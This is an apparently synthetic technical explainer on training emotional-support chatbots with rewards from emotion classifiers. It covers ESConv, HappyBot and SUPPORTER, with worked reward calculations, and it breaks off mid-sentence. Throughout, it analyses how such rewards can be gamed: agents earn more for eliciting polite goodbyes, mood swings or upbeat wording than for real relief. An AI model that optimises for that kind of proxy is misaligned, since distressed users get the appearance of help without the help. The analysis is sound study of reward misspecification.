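# Rewarding emotional-support agents for positive user emotion, as read by classifiers

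## Emotional-support agents and the idea of rewarding a happier reply

In an emotional-support conversation, a person in distress talks to someone who tries to ease that distress and help with its cause. The helper may be a friend, a trained volunteer or software. In *Dialogue Model and Response Generation for Emotion Improvement Elicitation*, Lubis, Sakti and colleagues (2019) make the usual argument for software, which is that people can reach it anywhere and at any hour. The person seeking support is the user, and the software giving it is the agent.

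Some developers train emotional-support agents by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system's behaviour so that it earns more of a numerical reward. To compute the reward, a model called an emotion classifier scores each of the user's messages for emotions or for positive and negative sentiment. The reward rises as the messages become more positive. The method therefore assumes that a person who writes a more positive reply feels better, and this assumption is hard to check.

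### ESConv

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) defined the task in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* and collected a dataset for it called ESConv. Much of the later work builds on theirs. In their definition, the user arrives with a problem and a negative emotion, whose intensity is rated from 1 to 5. The agent, which knows none of this at the start, has to find out what the problem is, comfort the user, and then offer suggestions or information that help the user act. The conversation is effective if the user feels the emotion less intensely at the end, whatever they write.

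Liu and colleagues adapted Clara Hill's Helping Skills Theory to the kind of support that friends and family give. The theory's three stages are exploration, insight and action. Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting because insight requires the helper to reinterpret the other person's behaviour and feelings, which they thought too risky for people without experience.

In ESConv, crowdworkers played both the seeker and the supporter. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. Before the chat, the seeker picked a problem and an emotion from short lists, rated the emotion's intensity and described the situation. In about three quarters of the conversations the problem was current; in the rest the seeker drew on an earlier experience. After every two new messages from the supporter, the seeker rated how much those messages had helped them feel better,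 from one to five stars. After the chat, the seeker rated the emotion's intensity again. The published dataset has 1,053 conversations and 31,410 utterances, about 30 per conversation. A small number of conversations lack the final intensity rating because the seeker didn't finish the last survey. In *FiSMiness*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained on a different version with roughly 1,300 conversations and 38,000 utterances.

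Liu and colleagues print one conversation in detail. It begins with a student whose school closed without warning during the pandemic. The student reports anxiety at intensity 5 and opens with "I feel so frustrated." The supporter asks why, sympathises, says they would have been frustrated too, and suggests talking to parents or a close friend. Partway through, the student is still worrying about final exams. The student's last message thanks the supporter and continues, "I feel better and will take some action this week," and the closing intensity is 2.

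Across ESConv, the average intensity of seekers' negative emotion falls from 4.04 to 2.14, but this fall is not a reliable measure of how much the conversations helped. Liu and colleagues discarded conversations that seekers abandoned or that ran to fewer than 16 utterances. To be approved, a remaining conversation had to meet three of four criteria on the supporter's side, one of which was a fall in intensity of at least one point. When a conversation passed without such a fall, they usually concluded that the seeker had misread the scale as measuring how positive they felt, and they revised the ratings by hand in 92% of 130 such cases. The average fall is therefore partly a result of how conversations were selected. The dataset also has no comparison group of people who spent the same 23 minutes talking about something else.

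### What a person feels, writes and scores

Much of the confusion about these rewards comes from failing to distinguish three quantities. All three concern valence, which is how positive or negative an emotion or a text is, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Expressed affect* is the emotion that the user's words convey to a reader, whatever the user feels. *Inferred affect* is the score that a classifier or language model assigns to those words. *Relief* is a reduction in distress that the user feels and that lasts beyond the closing message. An *affect reward* is a reward computed from inferred affect.

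Suppose three people end their chats as follows (the messages and the scores are invented).

- "Thank you so much, you've been lovely. Have a great evening!" The writer is as anxious as at the start and is being polite. A classifier gives the message 0.95.
- "I'm in tears. I've never told anyone about the night my dad died." The writer has at last said something that had weighed on them for years, and will sleep better all week. The score is 0.15.
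- "I feel so much calmer. I'm going to ring my sister tomorrow and tell her." The writer means it, and the calm lasts. The score is 0.90.

An agent that learns from these scores gets the highest reward for the person it did not help and the lowest for one of the two it did. The classifier scored all three messages correctly, since the polite one is positive and the tearful one is sad. Classifiers can also make mistakes. "Oh great, another breathing exercise" sounds irritated to a human reader, but a classifier that relies on the word "great" may score it as pleased. A better classifier would fix the sarcastic case but not the polite one, because the polite user's words don't match their feelings.

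Real transcripts can be just as hard to judge from the words. Liu and colleagues show a chat between one of their trained models and a user whose sadness about a friend's drinking has an intensity of 5. The user wonders about cutting off contact for a while, the model calls this "a great idea", and the user ends by saying the chat was nice and they feel better now. The printed example has no intensity rating after the chat. The user may have felt relief, or may only have been offering the thanks and good wishes that end almost any conversation.

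### Reinforcement learning for dialogue

Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate the replies that ESConv's supporters had written. When people chatted with versions of a model from before and after this training, 73% preferred the trained version's support overall and 20% preferred the original's. Reinforcement learning adds a reward based on what happens to the user after a reply, which imitation training doesn't take into account.

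The *state* is the conversation so far, and the *response* is what the agent says next. The agent chooses its response using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible response given the state. Each response receives a numerical *reward*, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Because a good response may lead to higher rewards only several turns later, the usual practice is to credit each response with its *return*, the sum of all the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted.

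The *policy gradient* is the most direct way to make the change. The agent holds a conversation, and for each response it gave, training moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to

(G − b) × ∇ log π(response | state)

Here π is the policy, G is the return, and the term with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make this response more likely in this state. The *baseline* b estimates the return the agent would normally get from that state. The update makes a response more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Without a baseline, valence scores between 0 and 1 would push up the probability of every response the agent tried, some a little more than others, and learning would be slow and noisy.

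In an invented example, an agent trained with an affect reward speaks three times, and the user's replies score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the return for the agent's first response is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 1.12. If the baseline is 0.9, training makes that response more likely. If the last reply had scored 0.3 instead, the return would be about 0.71, below the baseline, and training would make the same first response less likely. The score of the user's final message, where polite thanks tend to appear, can therefore determine whether training reinforces the agent's first response.

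### From eliciting an emotion to rewarding it

The idea of trying to influence the other person's emotion is older than these agents. Most earlier research on emotion in text estimated the writer's feelings. In *Predicting and Eliciting Addressee's Emotion in Online Dialogue*, Hasegawa, Kaji and colleagues (2013) instead studied how a response affects the person who receives it. They gathered roughly 300 million Japanese exchanges from Twitter and labelled messages automatically, using about ten expressions for each of eight emotions (such as "glad" or "happy" for joy). When a message had such a label, they assumed that the message just before it had caused the emotion.

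Their own example shows how much that assumption leaves unverified. One person turns down dinner because of a fever, the other hopes they feel better soon, and the first replies, "Thanks. I'm happy to hear you say that." The reply is labeled as joy, though the fever has presumably not gone down.

Hasegawa and colleagues used these labels to train classifiers to predict the recipient's emotion from the response. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.50. It rose to 0.57 when they also had the recipient's previous message, so the emotion in a reply depends partly on how the person already felt. The researchers also built a generator that aimed to produce a chosen emotion. Two judges, who were not the recipients, guessed how a recipient would feel after reading responses to 396 test messages. They agreed that the generator's response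 would produce the intended emotion in 92 cases, compared with 74 for a generator with no target emotion.

The targets in that work included anger and sadness, but a group at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology narrowed the aim to making people feel better. *Eliciting Positive Emotional Impact in Dialogue Response Selection* (2017) replaced the separate targets with a generally positive effect. In *Eliciting Positive Emotion through Affect-Sensitive Dialogue Response Generation*, Lubis, Sakti and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to write responses instead of selecting them. The training data came from crowdworkers, who saw pairs of candidate responses and chose the one with the more positive emotional impact. In a later summary, *Affect-sensitive Dialogue Response Generation for Positive Emotion Elicitation*, they reported that raters gave the model 3.39 for emotional impact,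 against 3.22 for a version without emotion information, a small but statistically significant difference. Naturalness scores were nearly identical.

In a second paper from that year, *Unsupervised Counselor Dialogue Clustering for Positive Emotion Elicitation in Neural Dialogue System*, Lubis, Sakti and colleagues (2018) criticised their earlier model for producing short, generic responses with positive affect. They also named their aim *positive emotion elicitation*, which means responding so that the other person's emotion becomes more positive. For this paper they recorded a professional counsellor with 30 participants, who had each just watched news or documentary clips chosen to make them angry or sad. Afterwards the participants went through the recordings and moved a cursor to mark how positive or negative they had felt at each moment. The emotion labels therefore came from the participants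 themselves, which is rare in this literature. None of the Nara systems used reinforcement learning.

The reward came from a less tender setting. Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, worked on a telephone service for bus times. The ordinary reward for such a system is 20 points if the caller gets the information, −10 if the call fails, and −1 for every extra turn. Shi and Yu replaced the flat −1, on turns where they had evidence of the caller's mood, with

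−5 × P(negative) − 1 × P(neutral) + 10 × P(positive)

where the probabilities came from a sentiment detector. They had trained it on 50 annotated calls, and of the 517 turns in those calls only 10 were positive. Nobody is delighted by a bus timetable, and in practice the term must have worked mainly as a fine for annoying people.

Shi and Yu trained their system on simulated callers, whose sentiment they took from recorded calls at a similar point in the conversation. The best version, which also penalised repeated questions and interruptions, had a final success rate of 94.3%, compared with 92.4% for the ordinary reward, and its calls were shorter. HappyBot and SUPPORTER later applied similar rewards to emotional conversation.

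### Why designers want this signal

The advantages Shi and Yu described apply almost unchanged to emotional support, including frequent feedback. A reward that arrives only at the end of a call makes learning slow, because the algorithm has to determine which of many responses earned it. An ESConv conversation has on average nearly 16 messages from the seeker, all of which a classifier can score, compared with about six star ratings and at most one closing rating of emotional intensity.

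Rewarding detected emotion also requires no human labeling once the detector exists, whereas ESConv needed hundreds of trained, paid supporters to produce about a thousand usable chats. Users don't have to rate the conversation either. ESConv's platform interrupted them every few messages to ask whether the chat was helping, which is tolerable in a paid study but much less so for someone who is upset late at night.

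Shi and Yu list another advantage, that sentiment does not depend on the user's goal, so a designer needs no knowledge of the domain. This was safe for bus times because the reward still included 20 points for a successful call, and they could use call success to judge separately whether the sentiment term had helped. Emotional support has no timetable against which to check success. The goal is the user's own relief, and the only direct record of it is the kind of rating that the affect reward lets a designer stop collecting.

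## Turning a user's message into a reward number

An emotion classifier usually outputs a probability for each of its labels, of which there may be two, seven, or 64. A designer has to convert these probabilities into one valence score per message, then convert the scores from a whole conversation into a reward. Both steps involve choices that change what the agent learns.

### Four scorers

The simplest scorer is a sentiment classifier with two labels, positive and negative. The probability of "positive" can serve directly as the valence. For *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a general-purpose language model, on sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and people's descriptions of times they felt a particular emotion (from the EmpatheticDialogues dataset). Their classifier was about 91% accurate.

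Shin and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the sentiment of the user's next message from the preceding exchange, using the first classifier's labels as the targets. The second model matched those labels about 71% of the time. If the first classifier were also about 91% accurate on dialogue messages, and the two models made their errors independently, the second would match a human reader about 67% of the time.

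DeepMoji learned from Twitter. Its developers trained it to predict which emoji a tweet contained, so the writer's own emoji served as the label and nobody had to annotate anything. For each message it outputs a probability for each of 64 common emoji. The researchers behind *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave every emoji a weight, higher for cheerful ones and lower for unhappy ones, and computed

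v = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆₄p₆₄

where p is an emoji's probability and w its weight. They chose the weights themselves after watching how DeepMoji performed on online chat. The resulting scores for users' messages correlated with the up and down votes that people gave the chatbots, which is some evidence that the weights were sensible.

Jochen Hartmann's 2022 emotion model gives probabilities for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, is titled *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*. For "I love this!" the model gives a probability of 0.977 to joy and less than 0.01 to every other label. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's positive-emotion score as the level of positive emotion in an utterance for its emotional-support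 system, SUPPORTER.

Hartmann drew the training text from six datasets. CrowdFlower, the Emotion Dataset and SemEval-2018 contain tweets, GoEmotions contains Reddit comments, ISEAR contains students' reports about their own emotions, and MELD contains lines from the sitcom *Friends*. He took 2,811 examples of each emotion, nearly 20,000 in total, and set aside a fifth for evaluation. The classifier was 66% accurate, while random guessing would be 14% accurate. Only three of the six datasets have a neutral label, and one of those is CrowdFlower. Demszky and colleagues note in *GoEmotions* (2020) that an earlier comparison of 14 emotion datasets found gaps in CrowdFlower's annotation quality.

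The fourth scorer is a large language model prompted for a rating. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people each hold three short conversations with a chatbot, on topics ranging from gratitude to depression. Separate instances of GPT-4 then rated the text from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), scoring each message on its own and also all of a user's messages from a conversation together. Dividing a rating by ten gives a valence between 0 and 1.

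A designer can rewrite a language model's prompt, for instance to tell it to disregard pleasantries, but can't do that with a fixed classifier. Specialised classifiers cost less to run. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Feng, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on task dialogues, small talk and psychological interviews. The specialised models were accurate and efficient in well-defined settings, while language models were more robust with larger sets of emotions and looser conversation. Emotional support seems closer to the conditions that favoured language models.

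### How support talk gets misread

People in distress often don't say how they feel the way reviewers and people on social media tend to, and when they do feel better, they may just sound ordinary.

If the valence is simply the probability of joy, a user who moves from despair to calm gets no credit for it. Suppose the seven-label model gives "I can't see any way out of this" a joy probability of 0.01, with 0.95 for sadness. It gives "I slept, and I'm seeing the doctor on Tuesday" 0.02 for joy, with 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for sadness. (These readings are invented.) The joy score has hardly moved. A better conversion subtracts the four unpleasant emotions and rescales the result:

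v = (1 + P(joy) − P(anger) − P(disgust) − P(fear) − P(sadness)) / 2

If the other unpleasant emotions are negligible, the valence rises from 0.03 to about 0.49, even though the user has not yet written anything cheerful. The two-label classifier has no neutral label, so its score for such a message depends on which film reviews the wording resembles.

Thanks cause the opposite problem, because some classifiers give them the same label as relief. GoEmotions labels gratitude and relief separately, but a model with only seven labels has to combine categories. The Hugging Face card for one such model lists both under joy, along with optimism, admiration, approval, caring and several others. Even a classifier that learned this grouping perfectly would therefore give "Thanks, bye" and "I can finally breathe" the same label.

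People also thank chatbots for replies that offer very little. In a conversation from *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), a chatbot tells the user "you are so good for you... you are so good..." and the user replies, "thanks, i appreciate that."

Emotion classifiers are known to misread sarcasm. The developer of Hugging Face's *distilbert emotion*, a model trained on 16,000 tweets, lists sarcasm, irony and negation among its possible errors. Negation matters especially here because users often describe improvement by naming the bad feeling, as in "I'm not as scared as I was." DeepMoji's emoji training helped with sarcasm, since models built on it clearly beat earlier ones on the standard tests. But those tests don't show how it would handle the flat, tired irony people use about their own lives.

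Hope often appears in sad messages, such as "I still cry most nights, but I rang my sister this morning." The *distilbert emotion* model can return only one emotion for this message. Hartmann's model returns seven probabilities, but they sum to one, so a higher probability of sadness leaves less for joy. Scoring each sentence separately and keeping all the scores would preserve the hope, but the designer then has to decide how to combine them.

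The emotion in a message can be unclear without the preceding turn. "Yes, I did it" might express pride or guilt. When Shi and Yu labelled bus-information calls, they gave the annotators the whole dialogue history because they found the task difficult without it. With the history, two annotators reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Giving a model the earlier turns of a conversation doesn't always help it recognize emotion. *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition* (2025) varied how many preceding turns a language model received and measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the emotions equally, however rare. On IEMOCAP, macro F1 rose from 0.465 with no context to 0.536 with five turns and about 0.567 with ten. On MELD and EmoryNLP, the score was highest with no context, at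 0.576 and 0.547, and fell to roughly 0.5 with ten turns.

A difference between the datasets may explain this. According to *In-Context Examples Matter* (2025), IEMOCAP consists of conversations between two people, while MELD and EmoryNLP both come from *Friends* and have conversations among several characters. In a two-person conversation, the speaker is nearly always responding to the preceding turn. An emotional-support chat also has two parties, so I expect context to help a scorer there, but none of these experiments tested a scorer on one.

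### Error rates measured on dialogue

The 91% and 66% above come mostly from text that is not conversation. On real phone calls, Shi and Yu's detector reached an average F1 of 0.686 when it used the caller's voice, the words, and signs such as interruptions and repeated questions. The words alone gave 0.664. Eight such signs, with no words or voice, gave 0.596, and the most useful was the number of times the caller had interrupted so far. A text-only scorer for chat can't detect interruptions, but a designer could record similar signs, such as a user repeating a question or starting over.

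Language models still make many errors when labeling emotions in conversations. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) tested four open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, without giving them any labeled examples. On DailyDialog, a set of English-practice conversations, their macro F1 was between 0.32 and 0.41. Their weighted F1, which counts each emotion in proportion to how often it occurs, was between 0.63 and 0.77. On the other two datasets, the best macro F1 scores were 0.520 and 0.309. Larger commercial models may do better.

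The weighted figures look respectable mainly because most of DailyDialog is neutral. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that 83.2% of turns are neutral, 12.5% happy, 1.1% sad and 0.1% fearful. A program that always answered "neutral" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.76, if neutral turns count towards the average. Three of the four language models scored below that. The program's macro F1 would be 0.13, which better reflects its ability to recognize emotions.

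The emotions that matter most for a support agent are rare in DailyDialog. About a hundred of its 102,879 turns express fear, so a scorer could misjudge all of them and its weighted F1 would barely change. Fear and sadness are common in support conversations, so a designer who wants the scorer's error rate there has to label some of those conversations.

Hartmann's balanced training set has the reverse problem, because a model trained on as much disgust as neutral text may label ordinary remarks as emotional. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 66% of happy turns and wrongly labels 5% of neutral ones as happy. On DailyDialog's mix of turns, it would correctly label about 8.3% of all turns happy and wrongly label 4.2%, so a third of its "happy" labels would be false. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* measures such errors as the rate at which a model predicts an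 emotion that no human annotator chose.

Systematic scoring errors distort the reward more than random ones. If a scorer is too high on some messages and too low on others at random, the errors average out over many conversations and training only takes longer. If it always scores thanks too high, reinforcement learning will make the agent more likely to give responses that draw thanks. A scorer with 80% accuracy and random errors could therefore make a better reward than one with 90% accuracy whose errors all come from scoring polite messages too high.

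### Four ways to reward a conversation

Suppose the user writes T messages, and the scorer gives them valences v₁, v₂, …, v_T. The user writes the first message before the agent responds, so the agent can't have affected v₁.

A *level* reward gives the agent the valence of each later message. Over a whole conversation, it comes to

v₂ + v₃ + … + v_T

A *change* reward gives the agent the difference between each message and the one before:

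r_t = v_t − v_{t−1}

A *transition* reward gives a fixed bonus whenever the user moves from negative to positive. With 0.5 as the boundary,

r_t = 1 if v_{t−1} < 0.5 and v_t ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

A *final-score* reward gives v_T at the end and nothing before.

The change rewards have a convenient property. With four messages and no discounting, they add up to

(v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂) + (v₄ − v₃) = v₄ − v₁

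Summing the changes in valence between consecutive user messages cancels every score except the first and last. The total is the last valence minus the first, however long the conversation is, so a change reward is a final-score reward adjusted for how bad the user felt at the start.

The cancellation helps in emotional support, where an agent may ask a painful question that makes the user's next message sadder. If the user later recovers, the drop doesn't reduce the agent's total reward, whereas under the level reward the sad message lowers the total permanently. Classifier errors on messages in the middle of the conversation cancel too. But any error on the last message counts in full, and people often say thank you there, which a classifier may mistake for feeling better.

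A level reward favours long conversations because valence is never negative, so another message can't lower the total. Ten messages after the first, each at 0.2, would earn 2.0, more than any conversation in the example below. Averaging instead of summing fixes this. The transition reward depends on where the boundary lies. The agent earns the full bonus when a user goes from 0.49 to 0.51 but nothing when a user goes from 0.1 to 0.45.

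The study that used DeepMoji defined its transition reward differently. It checked whether the most positive point in the conversation came after the most negative one, on the reasoning that sentiment should improve as the conversation goes on. It tested both this and the plain sentiment reward on live users.

### Three conversations

Here are three invented conversations, each with four user messages. In the first, the user gradually feels better. In the second, the user's mood jumps up and down. In the third, the user gets no relief but thanks the agent warmly on leaving.

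| Conversation | Valences | Level | Change | Upward crossings of 0.5 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady relief | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Mood swings | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Closing thanks | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |

Most people would want the agent to learn from the first conversation, but it ties for last under all four rules. The level and transition rewards favour the conversation with mood swings, while the change and final-score rewards favour the one with the polite goodbye. The DeepMoji version of the transition reward scores all three the same, because in each one the high point comes after the low point.

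Discounting doesn't fix the change reward. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, the return for the agent's first response is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.3, or about 0.52, for steady relief. It is 0.55 for the mood swings and 0.67 for the closing thanks. Heavier discounting gives the goodbye less weight but favours the mood swings, whose first jump comes early. At 0.5, the discount in the DeepMoji experiments, steady relief and closing thanks tie at about 0.28 and the mood swings get 0.45. The mood swings score higher than steady relief at every discount below 1.

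Leaving out the last message does help. The change rewards are then 0.3 for steady relief, 0.1 for the closing thanks and 0 for the mood swings, which is the order most people would choose. The level reward still puts the mood swings first, 0.8 to 0.6. However, a sincere "I feel so much calmer" no longer counts if it is the user's last message. People also tend to say thank you more than once, so an earlier polite message may still be counted. A designer could instead have a language model decide which messages are farewells, but then the reward would also depend on that judgement.

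Even a change reward that handled goodbyes well would depend on how users felt at the start. In Heffner and colleagues' chatbot conversations, users' sentiment rose between their first and last messages on seven topics, including depression and hurt feelings, and fell on five, including gratitude and "perfect day". Someone who begins with their happiest memory can't become much more positive. An agent with a change reward would thus tend to earn more with sad users than with cheerful ones, however good its responses were. The baseline in the policy gradient corrects for some of this if it accurately estimates how users in each state usually respond.

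### Comparing a response with its alternatives

A more direct approach is to find out what would have happened if the agent had responded differently. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems that help people with practical tasks such as booking a restaurant, with a signal called the *emotion advantage*.

At a given point in the conversation, the agent generates several alternative responses. A simulated user, which is a model that plays the person, reacts to each one with a message and an emotion label such as satisfied, dissatisfied or neutral. Feng and colleagues convert the label into a number m, which is +1 for a positive emotion, 0 for neutral and −1 for a negative one. The reward for response i is

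(mᵢ − average of m) / standard deviation of m

where the average and standard deviation are over all the alternatives. If every alternative leads to the same value, they discard the whole group. The conversation continues from one of the responses, which they pick at random. Because the simulated user supplies the label itself, no classifier has to infer it from the text.

Suppose the user is angry and the agent tries four responses. One leaves the user neutral and three leave them dissatisfied, so m is 0, −1, −1 and −1. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the first response gets a reward of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. This method rewards the first response for being the best of the four, whereas a level reward would give it zero, the same as a dull response to a contented user.

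The comparison can also cancel out closing thanks, which no formula in the table does. If the user was about to leave and would have thanked the agent whatever it said, all the alternative responses get +1, so the group has no variation and doesn't affect training. This fails when only one response prompts the user to say goodbye, because that response then gets the credit for the thanks.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rarer successes larger rewards, which risks over-rewarding luck. If one response in eight gets a satisfied reply and the other seven get neutral ones, the successful response's reward is about 2.65. If four of the eight get satisfied replies, each of those four gets a reward of only 1. When a simulated user's reactions vary somewhat at random, some of the rare successes will be luck.

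The emotion advantage also covers only the next message. Feng and colleagues add a separate reward for completing the task, which covers the whole dialogue. An agent trained on the emotion advantage alone would learn to avoid a painful question that makes a user cry now but feel better by the end of the week. Computing the emotion advantage also requires several reactions from the same person to the same moment, which a real user can't give.

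## Scoring the agent's words or the user's next reply

Recorded conversations are the cheapest training material for a support agent, but they contain users' replies only to what the human supporter said, not to new responses the agent produces. The designer can score the agent's own words, or have a model predict what the user would write next and score that reply.

### HappyBot

Shin and colleagues tried both rewards with HappyBot. In one version, the reward was the sentiment score of the agent's own sentence. In the other, which they called sentiment look-ahead, the reward was the predicted sentiment of the user's next message. The prediction came from the model that matched their sentiment classifier's labels about 71% of the time.

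Suppose a user writes "My dog died this morning", and the agent could respond "Wonderful, what a lovely day!" or "I'm so sorry. How long did you have him?" Scoring the agent's words favours the first response, though it is callous, because it is more positive. A look-ahead model trained on ordinary conversations would probably predict an angry reply to the first response and a gentler reply to the second. At 71% accuracy, though, it would get many subtler choices wrong.

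Shin and colleagues had three people rate each model's responses in 50 dialogues. The average empathy rating was 3.01 without reinforcement learning, 3.18 with the own-sentence reward and 3.33 with look-ahead. The order is as hoped, but each average rests on only 150 ratings. If individual ratings varied by about one point, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.12. The gap of 0.32 between look-ahead and no reinforcement learning would be hard to explain by chance, but the gap of 0.15 between the two rewards could easily be noise. The raters were judging someone else's conversation, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether the user felt better.

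In the master's thesis *Learning to converse with empathy in open-domain dialogue systems*, Shin (2020) analysed the weaknesses of the approach and proposed three improved look-ahead rewards. The model trained with the best one significantly outperformed the other models on empathy, relevance and fluency.

### How SUPPORTER produces a response

SUPPORTER applies the idea to ESConv, where the conversations are longer and the users have a problem to solve. Zhou and colleagues first trained a small version of the chatbot BlenderBot to imitate ESConv's supporters, using five passes through the data. At this stage they also trained eight *experts*, small networks that each specialise in one prediction.

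Four of these are emotion experts. Two predict the positive and negative emotions in the user's latest message, and the other two predict those in the user's next message. ESConv's messages had no emotion labels this fine-grained, so Zhou and colleagues used COMET, a model that makes commonsense inferences, to suggest ten likely emotional reactions for each message. They then used a dictionary of word valences to sort the reactions into positive and negative.

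The other four are keyword experts, which predict words likely to appear in the response or in the user's next message. They draw on a graph of 2,433 keywords, with links between words that tend to occur together in neighbouring messages. In Zhou and colleagues' example, "close" (from a message about a school closing) links forward to "understand" and "frustrated".

To respond, SUPPORTER goes through these steps:

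1. It encodes the conversation so far, and each expert transforms the result in its own way.
2. The policy picks one expert, and the decoder, the part of the model that writes text, turns that expert's output into a short prompt.
3. The model adds the prompt to the conversation, and the policy picks an expert again.
4. After the second pick, the decoder writes the response.

Zhou and colleagues trained the choice of experts with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, using a learned baseline. The decoder still learns to reproduce the human supporters' replies, so reinforcement learning affects the wording only indirectly, through the choice of experts and the encoding of the conversation.

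The return in this system sums the rewards for only the two picks that lead to one response, with a discount factor of 0.99. It doesn't include rewards from later turns of the conversation.

### The four rewards

After each pick, the model generates a response and four formulas score it. In these formulas, f(x) is the positive-emotion score that Hartmann's classifier gives a text x, y is the agent's response, and c₁, …, c_T are the user's messages up to the current turn T. M is the maximum number of turns, which Zhou and colleagues set to 10.

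The *conversation-level* reward is

R_conv = sum over t = 1 to T of cos(π/2 × t/M) × (f(y) − f(c_t))

It compares the positivity of the agent's response with that of each message the user has already written. The *turn-level* reward is

R_turn = cos(π/2 × T/M) × cos(π/2 × |f(y) − f(c_next)|)

where c_next is the user's next message. This reward is highest when the agent's response is exactly as positive as that message, and it falls as the two move apart in either direction.

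Neither formula is a level or change reward, because the agent can affect the score only through f(y), the positivity of its own words.

The remaining two rewards are for coherence. Zhou and colleagues trained one classifier to tell real responses from randomly drawn ones given the context (85% accurate) and another to do the same with the user's next message (77% accurate). They multiply each classifier's score by a factor that is 1 if the graph links all of the response's keywords to keywords in the text being compared, and about 0.37 if it links none.

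The total reward is

0.1 × R_conv + 1.0 × R_turn + 0.1 × (coherence with context) + 1.0 × (coherence with next message)

Zhou and colleagues chose the weights by trying 0.1 and 1.0 for each reward. Only the two rewards that depend on the user's next message ended up with a weight of 1.0.

### Whose reply the next message was

Zhou and colleagues describe the turn-level reward as capturing feedback from the user's next turn. It can only be feedback if the user has read the agent's response. Nothing in the training procedure produces a new user message, and the "future" emotion experts learn from the next message in the dataset. *Code for Supporter* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists a preprocessed dataset and the reward models among the requirements for training, but no simulated user. So c_next is almost certainly the message recorded in ESConv, which the user wrote in reply to the human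 supporter.

Suppose the human supporter asked, "Is there anyone you can talk to?" and the user wrote, "My sister, but she's abroad." If SUPPORTER suggests going for a walk instead, the turn-level reward depends on whether the suggestion is about as positive as the user's remark about the sister. The coherence reward depends on whether that remark makes sense after the suggestion. The user never saw the suggestion, so their reaction to it is unknown.

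The agent can't see the user's recorded reply when choosing a response, so over many conversations it learns to match the tone that users tend to have at similar points. That could be a sensible way to avoid jarring people. But two equally positive responses get the same turn-level reward, even if one would have helped the user and the other would have hurt them.

### The reward at turn 2

In an invented example, a conversation is at turn 2 of 10, and the user's two messages so far have positive-emotion scores of 0.05 and 0.10. The agent could give an empathic response that scores 0.10, such as "That sounds exhausting, I'm so sorry", or an upbeat one that scores 0.95, such as "You'll be brilliant, I just know it!" Both responses earn the same coherence rewards.

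The cosine weights for turns 1 and 2 are 0.988 and 0.951. The conversation-level rewards are

- empathic: 0.988 × 0.05 + 0.951 × 0 = 0.05
- upbeat: 0.988 × 0.90 + 0.951 × 0.85 = 1.70

Multiplying by 0.1 reduces these to 0.005 and 0.17. The turn-level reward depends on the recorded next message. If it scores 0.10, the empathic response matches it perfectly and gets 0.951, while the upbeat one gets 0.951 × cos(π/2 × 0.85), or 0.22. If the recorded message scores 0.90, the rewards are 0.29 and 0.95. Adding the two parts gives these totals:

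| Recorded next message | Empathic response | Upbeat response |
|---|---|---|
| Still sad (0.10) | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Cheerful (0.90) | 0.30 | 1.12 |

The conversation so far and the agent's responses are identical in both rows. The user's reply to something a human supporter had said determines which response does better.

The small weight on the conversation-level reward strongly affects these scores. With a weight of 1.0, the upbeat response would get 1.92 even when the recorded user was still sad, and the empathic one would get 1.00.

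### Do the cosine weights do what their designers intended?

Zhou and colleagues wanted empathy to dominate early in the conversation and elicitation later, so the gap in positivity between the agent's response and the user's messages should grow. But the weight cos(π/2 × t/M) shrinks from 0.99 at turn 1 to 0 at turn 10, which looks like the opposite of what they intended.

The conversation-level reward works better than it looks because it adds a term at every turn. If the response becomes slightly more positive, the reward rises in proportion to the sum of all the weights so far, which is 0.99 at turn 1, 1.94 at turn 2, 4.35 at turn 5 and 5.85 at turn 9. The incentive to sound positive grows as the conversation goes on because there are more messages to compare with, and the shrinking cosine weights only slow that growth.

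It also means the agent's response mostly gets credit for being more positive than the user was at the start, when people tend to be saddest, even if the user has cheered up since. At turn 9, the user's first message has a weight of 0.99 and their latest has 0.16.

The turn-level reward is harder to reconcile with its purpose, which Zhou and colleagues say is to encourage a smaller gap between the agent's response and the user's next message towards the end of the conversation. The weight on that gap falls to zero by turn 10, so the agent gains less and less from closing it.

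The two rewards together determine how positive a response has to be to earn the most. If W is the sum of the conversation-level weights so far, the best response is more positive than the user's next message by a gap d, where

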